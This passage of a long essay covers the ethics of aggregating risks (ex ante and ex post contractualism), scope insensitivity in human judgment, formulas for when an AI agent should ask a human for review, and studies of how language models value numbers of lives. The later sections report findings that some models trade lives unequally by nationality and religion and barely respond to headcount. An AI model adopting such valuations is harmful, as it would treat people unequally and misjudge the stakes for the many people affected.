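But the expected strongest complaint is a poor guide to how many people will die. With ten million pedestrians, it is already close to a complaint against one certain death, and with eight billion it is hardly any stronger, although the expected number of deaths rises from ten to 8,000. The problem is worse if the risks are linked, for example if the faster cars share a software fault that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all ten million pedestrians. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths stay the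 same, but the chance that anybody dies falls to one in a million, so the expected strongest complaint shrinks to almost nothing. In *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, Steuwer (2021) regards this as a reason to look for a better version of the ex post approach, one that counts everybody's claims in each possible outcome.

He then argues that no such version works if we also want limited aggregation. His main example is Anne, a miner trapped underground. We can either rescue her or cure a very large number of sore throats, and a limited aggregationist would rescue her. But there is a tiny chance that she is already dead. If she is, nobody has a claim to the rescue, so the sore throats count, and enough of them can outweigh Anne's claim in the far more likely outcome where she is alive. Lazar finds the same flaw when he combines limited aggregation with ordinary expected value.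 He gives saving a life a value of 1,000,000 and curing a headache a value of 1. One patient has a 99 per cent risk of death, so treating that patient is worth 990,000. There is also a 0.1 per cent chance that the patient is fine, in which case the headaches of a billion other people count. That chance alone makes treating the headaches worth 1,000,000, so on this combined view we should let the patient die.

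We could avoid this by ignoring sore throats whenever a life might be at stake. But then a rescue with almost no hope of success would take priority over treating any number of people for chronic pain. We could instead discount each claim by its probability before deciding which ones count. Steuwer tests this with a ship that carried 10,000 people, of whom at most one is still alive, with about an even chance that nobody is. Each person then has about a one-in-20,000 chance of being the survivor. On this view, that chance is so small that we should abandon the ship and give minor benefits to a large crowd instead. But if the possible survivor were one known person with a 50 per cent chance of being alive, we should attempt the rescue. People adopt the ex post approach largely to avoid this preference for known victims.

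Steuwer concludes that his results favour judging limited aggregation ex ante. According to Francis, Steuwer has also defended saving Ted in the lottery case, provided that the draw is genuinely random and not just unknown to us. So his position is consistent, but it requires us to let 800 people die to save one.

### Fried's objection: gridlock or addition

Fried thinks that neither method works for contractualists. If the person who will die can reject a policy because of how it will turn out, somebody can reject almost anything, including building a bridge, running an airline or driving to work. She calls this "moral gridlock", a phrase she borrows from John Broome. She points out that Scanlon himself decided that a ban on risky activities would be "too confining" and allowed them if people take reasonable precautions. Fried suspects that deciding which precautions are reasonable means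 adding up costs and benefits after all.

The ex ante method avoids gridlock, but Fried argues that it usually gives the same answer as aggregation. In the speed-limit example, if the same ten million people are both the passengers and the pedestrians, each can compare their own risk with their own saved time, and each breaks even at 21 minutes a year. The official reached the same figure by adding up everyone's gains and losses. The two methods give different answers only when some people get more of the risk or less of the benefit, such as pedestrians who never use the cars. Fried accepts this exception but thinks such cases are relatively rare for bodily harm.

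One compromise is to use the ex post method for certain harms and the ex ante method for uncertain ones. But whether a harm is certain depends on how many actions we consider together. James Lenman holds that governments must be stricter than individuals because their policies affect so many people, and Fried applies this view to city driving. On this view, one driver might be allowed to go 40 miles an hour, being very unlikely to kill anyone, but the government would have to set the limit at 25, because over enough trips the higher speed is certain to kill somebody. Yet the limit governs the same trips the drivers make, and the risk of each trip is the same whoever assesses it.

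Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, also uses both methods but chooses between them for a different reason. He uses the ex ante method when everyone's claims align, because anyone who might later have a conflicting claim has a duty to waive it for the sake of the others. He uses the ex post method when there is a known conflict and nobody has such a duty. A policy-maker who merely confirms that individual choices are permissible needs no new social perspective on risk, but one who regulates a problem that arises from many combined choices should treat the regulation as their own act and then choose the appropriate method.

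Under Walen's test, an official who lets passengers choose a faster ride might only be confirming their choices. A company that speeds up its whole fleet with one software update is harder to describe that way. Applying the test still requires judging whether pedestrians have a duty to waive their claims, which is much of what people disagree about.

### Two attempts to combine the methods

Lazar sets four tests for any view that limits aggregation and can also handle risk:

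- Many small risks of death can outweigh one person's larger risk of death.
- No number of headaches can outweigh one person's high risk of death.
- Enough headaches can outweigh one person's very low risk of death.
- Enough minor benefits can sometimes justify a long series of such low risks, even when the series will probably kill somebody.

The pure ex ante view fails the test about many small risks. It would have us protect one person from a 50 per cent risk of death before protecting any number of people from a one-in-ten-million risk each. The ex post view fails the test about a long series, since it would rule out driving to the shop for popcorn once enough people did it. Its defenders could say that a series of acts is permissible if each act is, even though a single act with the same overall risk would be wrong. So ten million separate car trips might be acceptable even if one fleet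 update as dangerous as all of them combined were not. Lazar considers this reply possible but strained.

Lazar's own solution extends Voorhoeve's test of when people may save themselves instead of a stranger who stands to lose more. A person has a claim only if morality wouldn't require them to bear their risk for the sake of the people on the other side. Lazar measures that person's risk ex ante. He then adds up the harms that people on the other side might actually suffer, discounted by probability, and leaves out any that are trivial next to the person's own risk.

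A passenger could surely be required to give up an hour a year to prevent ten expected deaths. Lazar would probably say that a pedestrian could also be required to accept a one-in-a-million risk of death so that ten million people each save an hour, since he thinks a person must accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death to prevent nine million expected headaches. In that case nobody on either side has a claim, and the official may add up the hours and deaths and choose whichever limit does the most expected good. But if the higher limit were certain to kill one known pedestrian, that person would have a claim that no number of saved hours could outweigh.

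Lazar's view satisfies all four tests, but it requires a sharp distinction between a known victim and one victim among millions. Lazar defends the distinction by tying claims to respect, which depends on what we know when we act, but he admits that the argument needs more work. Steuwer also suspects that the problems of the ex post approach affect the ex post half of Lazar's view.

Francis reaches a similar result by a different argument. In his main example, a hundred Texans face certain death, and there is a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. We can either save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers. Full aggregation favours the New Yorkers, because 8,000,000 × 1/10,000 is 800 expected deaths. The usual ex ante view favours the Texans, because no New Yorker's small risk is comparable to a certain death. Most ex post views also favour the Texans,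 because there is only a one-in-10,000 chance that anybody in New York will die.

Francis would protect the New Yorkers without accepting full aggregation. He separates two things that philosophers had combined under the "strength" of a claim. Whether a claim is serious enough to count depends on the worst that could happen to the person, so a small risk of death always counts against a certain death. A claim's power to exclude smaller claims depends on the person's expected loss, so a small risk of death can't exclude a broken finger. We then add up the expected losses for the claims that count. The New Yorkers' claims do count, and their total expected loss of 800 outweighs the 100 on the other side.

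Francis argues against the ex post approach with another lottery. Bill holds one of a hundred million tickets and will die if his number comes up. We can either cancel the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. Surely we may prevent the broken fingers, since we already impose tiny risks of death on pedestrians when we drive somebody with a broken finger to hospital. Now suppose that 99 million people, including Bill, hold one ticket each. The chance that somebody dies is 99 per cent, and on the ex post view the fingers no longer count. But Bill's risk hasn't changed, and each of the others faces the same small risk, so no individual faces a 99 per cent risk of death. Francis thinks that treating the group's combined risk as if one person faced it is the same mistake as treating a million headaches as one enormous pain.

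The view has the uncomfortable consequence that we should prevent migraines for everyone in Texas rather than save one random Californian's life, if there are enough migraines. Joe Horton finds it bizarre to allow this while refusing to trade a known person's life for migraines. Francis responds with the example of seatback screens on planes. If air pollution is proportional to economic activity, making the screens causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year, yet few people think we must stop. We would probably feel differently if the factories leaked a chemical that was sure to kill a few known people with a rare allergy. The example shows that many people have the intuition Francis needs, but not that the intuition is right, because most passengers have never thought of the screens as causing deaths.

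| View | Raise the speed limit? | Texans or New Yorkers? |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | yes, if the total gain is worth ten deaths | New Yorkers |
| Ex ante contractualism | yes, if one passenger gains more than any pedestrian risks | Texans |
| Ex post, strongest complaint | no | Texans |
| Lazar's combined view | probably as under full aggregation | New Yorkers |
| Francis | as under full aggregation | New Yorkers |

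### When the agent should ask

Suppose an AI agent manages the fleet and could raise its speed without asking. Let q be each pedestrian's extra risk of death and v the cost of one death in dollars. As before, a review costs c, and r is the chance that it averts the danger. The agent should ask under full aggregation when

r·n·q·v > c

On the ex ante view without aggregation, the condition is

r·q·v > c

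On the ex post view, what matters is the chance that at least one person dies:

r·(1 − (1 − q)^n)·v > c

The headcount is missing from the ex ante condition, so if one person's risk is too small to justify a review, the agent never asks, however many people share that risk. With q at one in a million, r at one half and v at $10 million, the trigger points are:

| Cost of review | Full aggregation | Ex ante | Ex post |
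|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | above 20 people | never | above 20 people |
| $4 million | above 800,000 | never | above about 1.6 million |
| $6 million | above 1.2 million | never | never |

When review is cheap, the ex post trigger is almost the same as the linear one, because even a small chance of one death is enough to justify asking an employee. The two differ when review means something expensive, such as a long safety study. The ex post stakes can't exceed the value of a single death, so they never justify a study that costs more than $5 million, even if thousands of people will die.

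A designer could skip the cost comparison and require review once some victim is nearly certain. If the threshold were a 95 per cent chance of at least one death, review would start at about three million people. But an agent that updated the cars in one city of a million people at a time would have only a 63 per cent chance of killing somebody with each update, so it could cover ten such cities without review. The rule therefore works only if it applies to the whole policy rather than to each update. Even then, it would miss the shared software fault, because a one-in-a-million chance of ten million deaths is far below 95 per cent. The linear trigger would catch the fault, but would give it no more weight than ten scattered deaths.

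The views of Lazar and Francis suggest a trigger with two conditions. For small risks spread over many people, the agent adds up the expected harm and asks a human when the total is large enough to justify the burden of asking, including any delay to passengers. If the agent can tell that a particular person faces a high risk of death, it asks even when waiting would delay millions of passengers by a few minutes each.

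## Birds in oil ponds: how people misjudge large numbers

An AI agent that manages a fleet of cars can add up expected deaths if somebody gives it a formula. Without a formula, an organisation relies on its employees to notice when an action is serious enough to stop for, and their sense of how serious it is may hardly change with the number of people affected. The best-known evidence for this is a survey about birds.

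After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected claims for damage to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists put a price on such losses with contingent valuation, which means surveying people on what they would pay to prevent the harm. Exxon hired researchers at the Research Triangle Institute to find out how accurate the answers are. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) questioned 1,205 adults at two shopping malls near Atlanta. Everyone read that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States, and that wire nets over the ponds would prevent this. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds died each year. Participants then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year, through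 higher prices, for the nets.

The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The median was $25 in all three groups. The researchers had excluded 29 per cent of the answers, mostly from people who gave no figure or objected to the question, leaving about 285 people in each group. Their tests found no reliable difference between the groups.

If the answer rises by only 10 per cent when n increases a hundredfold, the exponent α in the stakes function S(n) = h·n^α is about 0.02. Individual answers varied widely, so the true gap between the smallest and largest groups could be nearer $37 than $8, but the exponent would still be below 0.1. A limited household budget explains why people didn't offer $8,000 to save a hundred times as many birds, but not why they offered only $8 more.

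Desvousges had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. A second experiment compared a plan to limit the damage from small oil spills with a plan that covered large spills too, and again people wouldn't pay more for the bigger plan. In 1993 a panel of experts convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration cited the bird study and recommended that any survey used to value such losses first show that people's answers rise with the size of the harm.

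### Judging a crowd by one member

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, explain the result as judgment by prototype. People imagine a typical case, perhaps one exhausted bird stuck in the oil, and answer according to how they feel about it. They imagine much the same bird whether 2,000 die or 200,000, so the number has little influence unless something draws attention to it. Similarly, people looking back on a painful medical procedure judge it by a typical moment and largely ignore how long it lasted. Adding milder pain at the end can make the whole episode seem less bad.

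Kahneman and his co-authors collected other surveys in which separate groups valued different quantities of the same thing. The last column below shows the surveys' results as exponents.

| What people paid for | Increase in quantity | Increase in payment | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving lives | 10 times | none | 0 |
| Saving birds from oil ponds | 100 times | 10 per cent | 0.02 |
| Protecting wilderness areas | 57 times | 28 per cent | 0.06 |
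| Removing a risk of death from chlorinated water | about 600 times | fourfold | 0.22 |
| Preventing non-fatal road injuries | 3 times | 29 per cent | 0.23 |

All of these exponents are well below even the square-root rule, and three of the five surveys were about harm to people.

### When the numbers are human lives

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues compare this with how we perceive light and sound. A candle makes a big difference in a dark room and almost none in a bright one. They suggest that each additional death likewise makes less of an impression when there are already many others, and call this psychophysical numbing. They describe an earlier study in which people's sense of how big a war was grew with the number of deaths to the power 0.32, so ten times as many deaths made a war seem only about twice as big. When people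 saw the same totals as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, which is almost linear.

Their own first experiment asked 54 students to imagine they were officials choosing between aid programmes. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students rated each against the same domestic projects, rather than against each other, on a scale from −6 to 6. The small-camp programme averaged 0.45 and the large-camp programme −0.20. This was a large effect by the usual statistical standard (a partial eta squared of about 0.14), but a difference of less than one point on the scale. When asked directly, 44 per cent thought it better to save lives in the small camp, 14 per cent preferred the large one and the rest had no preference. In a second experiment, 162 students also saw more benefit in saving a fixed number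 of lives when fewer were at risk.

Unlike the bird survey, these experiments kept the number of lives saved the same and changed only the size of the camp, so they show that people respond to proportions, not that they overlook the headcount. The result is also fragile. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues tried to replicate both experiments in *Numbing or sensitization?*, and FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes the outcome as mixed. Three attempts to replicate the first experiment failed, and people tended to favour the larger camp instead.

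Other psychologists think that sympathy weakens as soon as there is a second victim. In 2014, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues found that people felt more for a single child in need than for two, and donated more. They called this compassion fade. People also tend to help a particular person more readily than people who are only a statistic, which is known as the identifiable victim effect. Small and Loewenstein (2003) reported in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* that the effect occurs if the victim has already been determined, even when donors learn nothing else about them. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) tested whether explaining the effect to donors would correct it. Donors who learned about it gave less to identified victims but no more to statistical ones, so the total fell.

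Larger studies have mostly failed to find these effects. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments on identified victims and found a correlation of only 0.05. When Maier and colleagues adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate fell to 0.002. Maier's team also repeated the 2007 experiment, and FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* records that identifying the victim explained none of the variation in donations, with an upper limit of 0.3 per cent. Kogut and Ritov reported in 2005 that people respond most strongly to a victim who is both single and identified, but a replication with 1,835 Americans found no effect of either feature, alone or combined.

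The evidence that people neglect quantity is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they favour single victims. An organisation has good reason to worry that its reviewers will treat 50,000 affected customers much like 500, and little reason to worry that they will overreact to one named customer.

### Why the bird survey may exaggerate

Willingness to pay is an odd measure of how much something matters morally, because it also depends on people's income and on who they think should pay. While developing the questionnaires, Desvousges and colleagues found that many people were guessing what a programme would cost instead of saying what it was worth to them. Netting a pond costs the same however many birds land in it, so anyone who guessed the cost would give the same answer whichever of the three groups they were in. The researchers added a sentence to discourage this, but some people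 may have done it anyway.

The survey also gave the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route. The shares were "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent", so someone who paid attention to them would have thought all three problems were small.

Kahneman and his co-authors agree that the dollar answers aren't real prices. In a study of 37 public issues with 1,441 museum visitors, some people said what they would pay and others rated how important an issue was or how strongly they supported action on it. All these measures ranked the issues in much the same order. They conclude that a dollar answer mainly expresses how strongly somebody feels. This is a serious problem for a court that needs to set damages, but it makes the study more relevant to oversight, because an informal trigger relies on a reviewer's feeling that something is serious.

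Another objection is that each person in the bird survey saw only one number. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the study, later pointed out that shoppers normally see the alternatives they are choosing between, and that people tend to show more sensitivity to quantity when a survey offers several levels of harm side by side. Kahneman and colleagues also accept that it is hard to tell whether 20,000 dead birds is a lot without another figure to compare it with.

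Comparison doesn't fully solve the problem. In unpublished research by Kahneman and Ritov, people read that a species in a coastal preserve had declined by a certain percentage, and chose how much of a $40 contribution to spend on restoring it. They gave more for popular species and more for steeper declines. But a steeper decline added about the same amount for every species, when it should have added more for the animals they valued most. People were adding the two considerations instead of multiplying them. This could be harmless on a rating scale if the scale is logarithmic, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original values, but the pattern was just as clear in dollars.

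How serious a problem seems also depends on what people compare it with. When people judged a single issue, they rated damage to coral reefs as more important than a rise in multiple myeloma, a cancer, among the elderly (3.78 against 3.24). But people who had just considered the reefs rated the cancer at 4.26. The study's explanation is that we normally judge a problem against others of the same kind, so the reefs looked serious for an environmental problem and the cancer looked minor for a medical one. Likewise, a bank employee who handles account freezes all day will probably judge each one against other freezes rather than against everything else that could go wrong at the bank.

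### Can we trust our intuitions about enormous crowds?

If a hundred times as many dead birds hardly feels worse, perhaps most people would free Jones from the transmitter room only because they can't feel how many viewers would miss the football. The philosopher John Broome argues more generally that numbers such as tens of billions of people are "beyond intuition". If he is right, we shouldn't trust our sense that no number of headaches could outweigh a death.

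In *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, Wu considers a stagehand who collapses just before an opera. Helping him would briefly delay the show, and Wu imagines the audience growing to a googol people (10^100), more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. We picture a googol grains of sand much as we picture a trillion, so our reaction to such an audience may be worthless.

Wu thinks this doubt is especially awkward for limited aggregation. Suppose there is no emergency and the opera starts late because a careless manager forgot to call the conductor. If the delay to a googol people matters enormously, our intuitions badly underrate it, and we have little reason to trust them about the stagehand either. If it doesn't matter much even when no life is at stake, small harms don't seem to add up at all. Either answer favours one of the extreme views. Wu is unmoved by the delay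 and prefers the view that harms never add up, but acknowledges that a thousand deaths can seem disastrous when one doesn't. A limited aggregationist could say that the delay matters a great deal but still can't outweigh a life. They would then need to explain why they trust intuition about the stagehand but not about the delay.

Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, uses only numbers we can imagine to defend the intuition that torture is worse than any number of mild pains. Two years of torture seems worse than four years of mild hangnail pain, divided into one-minute pains. It seems just as clearly worse than eight, 16 or 128 years of such pain. Pummer argues that if enough hangnail pain were worse than the torture, we should become less confident that the torture is worse as the number of years rose. Many people don't, so their intuition would probably stay the same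 if they could imagine any number.

But 128 years may be far short of the tipping point. Pummer considers the suggestion that 10,000 hangnail pains are worse than one second of torture. At that rate, it would take about 1.2 million years of hangnail pain to match two years of torture. Even a stadium of 50,000 people with a year of pain each would reach only 4 per cent of that total. We could therefore feel equally confident that the torture is worse for every amount of hangnail pain we can imagine, whether or not a tipping point exists. Pummer's better reply is that many people stop accepting this exchange rate once the torture lasts minutes or hours. An hour of torture would correspond to about 68 years of hangnail pain. We can imagine both, and many people would still think the torture was worse.

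Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, also looks at the psychological evidence and finds the case for distrusting these intuitions unconvincing. The bird survey does reveal a mistake, because almost everyone would agree that 200,000 deaths are worse than 2,000. But somebody who would help the stagehand whatever the size of the audience isn't making that mistake, because they can accept that delaying more people is always worse while denying that any number of delays could be as bad as a death.

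The bias might also lie in how we react to one person. If people feel too much for single victims, Jones's claim may seem stronger than it is, which would support those who side with the viewers. The replications make this argument hard to rely on. Even if the bias exists, removing it may not increase concern for large groups. In the experiments by Small and colleagues, correcting for it only reduced giving to the single victim. An organisation that corrected its reviewers in the same way would review fewer harms to individuals and no more harms to large groups.

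So the psychology doesn't settle whether many headaches can outweigh a death. It is more relevant when many people face the same serious harm. Full and limited aggregation both imply that 50,000 people losing their benefits is far worse than 500 losing them, so a reviewer who feels little difference is wrong on either view.

### What to show a reviewer

An employee who decides by feel when to stop an AI agent is in effect applying a very low exponent to the number of people affected. Suppose, as before, that review is worthwhile once the stakes pass $10,000, and that each person could lose $1,000. The linear rule requires review above ten people. With an exponent of 0.32, the figure for war deaths, the employee would wait until about 1,300 people were affected. With 0.2, close to the figures for road injuries and chlorinated water, they would wait for 100,000, and with the 0.02 from the bird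 survey they would never ask for a review. The people in these studies were mostly shoppers and students, and a fraud analyst with years of experience may do better, but an organisation would have to test that before relying on it. It is safer to have software count the people affected and stop the agent when the count passes a limit, even if nobody finds the action alarming.

People are better suited to judging how bad the harm would be for one person, because they naturally imagine a typical case. A reviewer could consider what a frozen account would mean for an ordinary customer and for the worst-affected customer the software can find, since a typical case leaves out the one person in 10,000 who needs the money for medicine.

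Once the agent has stopped, the reviewer still needs help to understand the number. "40,000 accounts" is easier to judge if the screen also shows that no batch last month exceeded 300. The organisation should choose such comparisons in advance, because the same batch would look small next to one of a million. It should also avoid giving only a percentage. If the bank has ten million customers, 40,000 is 0.4 per cent, which sounds negligible. Since people tend to add severity and headcount instead of multiplying them, the screen should show the expected total loss as well as the two separate figures.

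An organisation could also ask a language model to judge how serious an action is, but that would only help if the model responds to large numbers better than people do.

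## Language models asked to value lives: how AI judges large numbers

The simplest way to give an AI agent an oversight trigger is to tell it to ask a human before doing anything serious. The agent then has to judge how serious each action is, including how much the number of people affected matters. Researchers have tested how language models respond to numbers of people by having them choose between outcomes, rate feelings, give to charity and answer moral dilemmas. In many of these tests the models respond only weakly to large numbers, but the result depends heavily on how the researchers ask. It is also unclear how well the answers predict what an agent would do.

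### A curve fitted to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only the answers A and B. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because some models pick one letter more often. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and several versions of Llama and Qwen.

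The researchers then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. They assumed that a model's score for an outcome varies from one question to the next, with an average μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same average score, the model picks each half the time. If the averages differ by as much as the square root in the formula, it picks the better one 84 per cent of the time. The average score is the outcome's utility. Among the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes produced circular preferences, so one ranking described their choices well.

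To study quantities, the researchers used outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives in a particular country. For each X they fitted the curve

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

The logarithmic curve often fitted very closely, but the researchers left out any X for which the error was large, and the plotted fits are for GPT-4o and amounts of wellbeing, not numbers of lives. On this curve, multiplying N by ten always adds a·ln 10, or about 2.3a. Going from one life to ten therefore adds as much utility as going from 100,000 to a million, although the first step saves nine more people and the second saves 900,000 more.

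The study's best-known results are its exchange rates between groups. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The flatness of the curve helps explain why the ratio is so large, because even a modest preference between nationalities corresponds to a large difference in the number of lives. If a is the same for both countries, ten American lives match one Japanese life when b is 2.3a higher for Japan, which is only as big as the gap between saving one person and saving ten.

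The fitted utilities also may not show how much a model values each option, because they come from how reliably it picks one option over another. A model might pick a million lives over 100,000 only as reliably as it picks ten over one, without treating the two differences as equally important. Gambles are a better test. Anyone who maximised the average of this logarithmic utility would be indifferent between saving 1,000 people for certain and tossing a coin to save either one person or a million, because (ln 1 + ln 1,000,000)/2 = ln 1,000. Yet the coin toss saves about 500,000 people on average. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models value a gamble at close to the average utility of its outcomes. If this is also true of gambles over lives, the flat curve reflects how the models value people and not just how consistently they answer.

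All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94 per cent of choices not used in the fitting. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same experiment, the newer models preferred saving more lives to saving fewer but also ranked people by nationality and religion. The Center for AI Safety has since applied the exchange-rate method to GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Grok and DeepSeek, comparing countries and companies.

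### Rating one outcome at a time

A forced choice presents two numbers to compare, but an agent deciding whether to ask usually has only one action to consider. Marks and Vollberg (2026) tested how much this matters in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.3, to rate from −50 to 50 how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12.

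When the models rated each amount in a separate prompt, their ratings rose with the amount to a power between 0.01 and 0.37. At 0.37, sixty times as much money feels about 4.5 times as intense, and at 0.01 it feels only 4 per cent more intense. Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the amounts with their earlier ratings in view and then all together in one prompt. The researchers repeated this with percentage gains and losses on a stock. The approximate exponents were:

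| How the model saw the outcomes | Money from gambles | Stock prices |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 |
| One at a time, with earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 |
| All in one prompt | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

The same model's valuations can appear almost unaffected by the size of a number or almost perfectly proportional to it, depending on what else is in the prompt. Marks and Vollberg note that people show a similar pattern. But their study was about small sums of money, and a model might treat a thousand deaths quite differently from a thousand pounds.

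The ratings were also a poor guide to what the models chose. When choosing between a gamble and a sure amount of money, five of the nine models that took this test accepted at least 94 per cent of the gambles with a higher expected value than the sure amount and at most 10 per cent of those with a lower one. Their ratings didn't reliably explain these choices better than the amounts of money did.

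### Giving less when more people are in need

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) used charity appeals to test 16 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model decided how much of an imaginary $5 to donate. Across ten experiments and 51,955 trials, Raiyan looked for the identifiable victim effect and for a weaker response as the number of victims grew.

In the basic experiment, the models gave an average of $4.06 to a person with a name and a story and $3.79 to victims described by statistics. The difference was 0.22 standard deviations, about twice the small effect found in an older meta-analysis of human studies. The models differed widely. Kimi K2.5 gave $4.36 to the identified victim and $3.18 to the statistical ones, while GPT-5.2 gave $3.27 to the identified victim and $3.95 to the statistical ones. Two models gave the full $5 every time.

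Another experiment varied the number of victims from one to three million. The average donation fell from $3.29 to $2.38, which corresponds to an exponent of about −0.02. The models gave $3.60 to one fully described child and $3.59 to eight such children.

A donation is an imperfect measure of how bad a model thinks a situation is. Five dollars buys the same food whether one person is hungry or three million are, and it makes a more noticeable difference to one person. A model could therefore think a famine is far worse than one hungry child and still see no reason to give more. It also can't give more than $5. Victim numbers explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in donations, and some models ignored them completely.

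Asking the models to think step by step about the situation and the donation's impact nearly tripled the victim effect, from 0.15 to 0.41 standard deviations. Asking them to reason about lives saved per dollar eliminated it. Explaining the effect to them beforehand left their donations to identified victims unchanged and reduced those to statistical victims. Telling an agent what to calculate might therefore help it count people properly, while a general instruction to think carefully may do little.

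### When the dilemma is a picture

Many agents work from screenshots or camera images as well as text. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether numbers still affect models' choices when they appear in images. They wrote dilemmas in which acting would save some people and sacrifice others, in ratios from 1:10 to 10:1. Each of six models received every dilemma in three forms: plain text, a picture of the scene that included the dilemma's text, and the model's own written description of the picture.

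When given text, most of the models were more willing to act when acting saved more people. Llama 3.2 90B acted about 10 per cent of the time when ten people would die to save one, and about 60 per cent of the time when one would die to save ten. When given the picture, it acted 30 to 35 per cent of the time whatever the ratio. LLaVA 1.6, an older model with little safety training, went from rarely acting to almost always acting. Qwen3-VL 32B was more consistent than the smaller 8B version, so the problem may be smaller in larger models. The other two models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

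Misreading doesn't seem to explain the change. The researchers checked that the models could accurately copy out the text in the pictures, and the models' answers changed much less when they worked from their own written descriptions. The study used no ratio above ten to one, so it doesn't show whether the models would distinguish a thousand people from a million. But if a picture can make a model overlook the difference between one death and ten, an agent that reads the number of affected customers off a screenshot may have the same problem.

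### Do forced choices reveal values?

If a model has to answer A or B, it will produce a ranking even if it has no preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested this on GPT-4o, using the same countries as the exchange-rate study. GPT-4o again valued some nationalities above others when the scale had no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" in every comparison when the scale included it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar problem across 24 models. When the models could answer that they had no preference or that it depends, they did so for 48 to 100 per cent of the questions about their preferences.

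This objection is stronger against the exchange rates than against the curve for numbers. "No preference" is a sensible answer when two groups differ only in nationality, but not when one option saves a thousand people and the other saves a million. Offering a neutral option would be a useful test of the curve, because a model that chose it when comparing a thousand lives with a million would be ignoring the number.

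When a model always answers A, whichever option is listed first, Mazeika and colleagues treat it as indifferent, and averaging over both orders gives a 50–50 preference. The fitted utilities then predict the model's other choices better. But a model that ignored both options and always answered A would get the same score. Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar across seven languages and several wordings. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), which used 18 moral dilemmas, excluded DeepSeek from its language comparison because the model kept choosing the same position. For the remaining eight models, translating the dilemmas into English changed the probability of an answer by about 20 percentage points on average.

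A model can answer the same question differently at different times. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) put the trolley problem, in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several, to GPT-4o. The share of answers in favour of the sacrifice fell from 30 to 14 per cent in nine days, with the same prompt and the same model. Details other than the number of people can also change a verdict. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) kept that number the same but added vivid suffering, a family member or an explicit benefit to dilemmas. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule.

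The question Mazeika and colleagues asked is also ambiguous. In Zhou and Ackerman's version, one outcome is that 1,000 people from a certain country are saved from terminal illness. That is good news, but it also implies that 1,000 people were terminally ill. A model asked which "implied state of the world" it prefers could reasonably consider both facts, so its answer may understate how much it values saving each additional person.

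### Preferences that don't affect the work

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the fitted utilities act as incentives. They told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that if it won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. The model wrote one version for an outcome it had ranked highly and another for an outcome it had ranked low. Other language models then compared the two versions without knowing which was which.

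If the models had cared about the outcomes as people might, we would expect them to write better when more was at stake. The judges preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome only 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than a competition with no outcome at stake. Telling the models directly to make an effort did improve the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they were capable of better. The researchers did not test the latest frontier models because they were too expensive.

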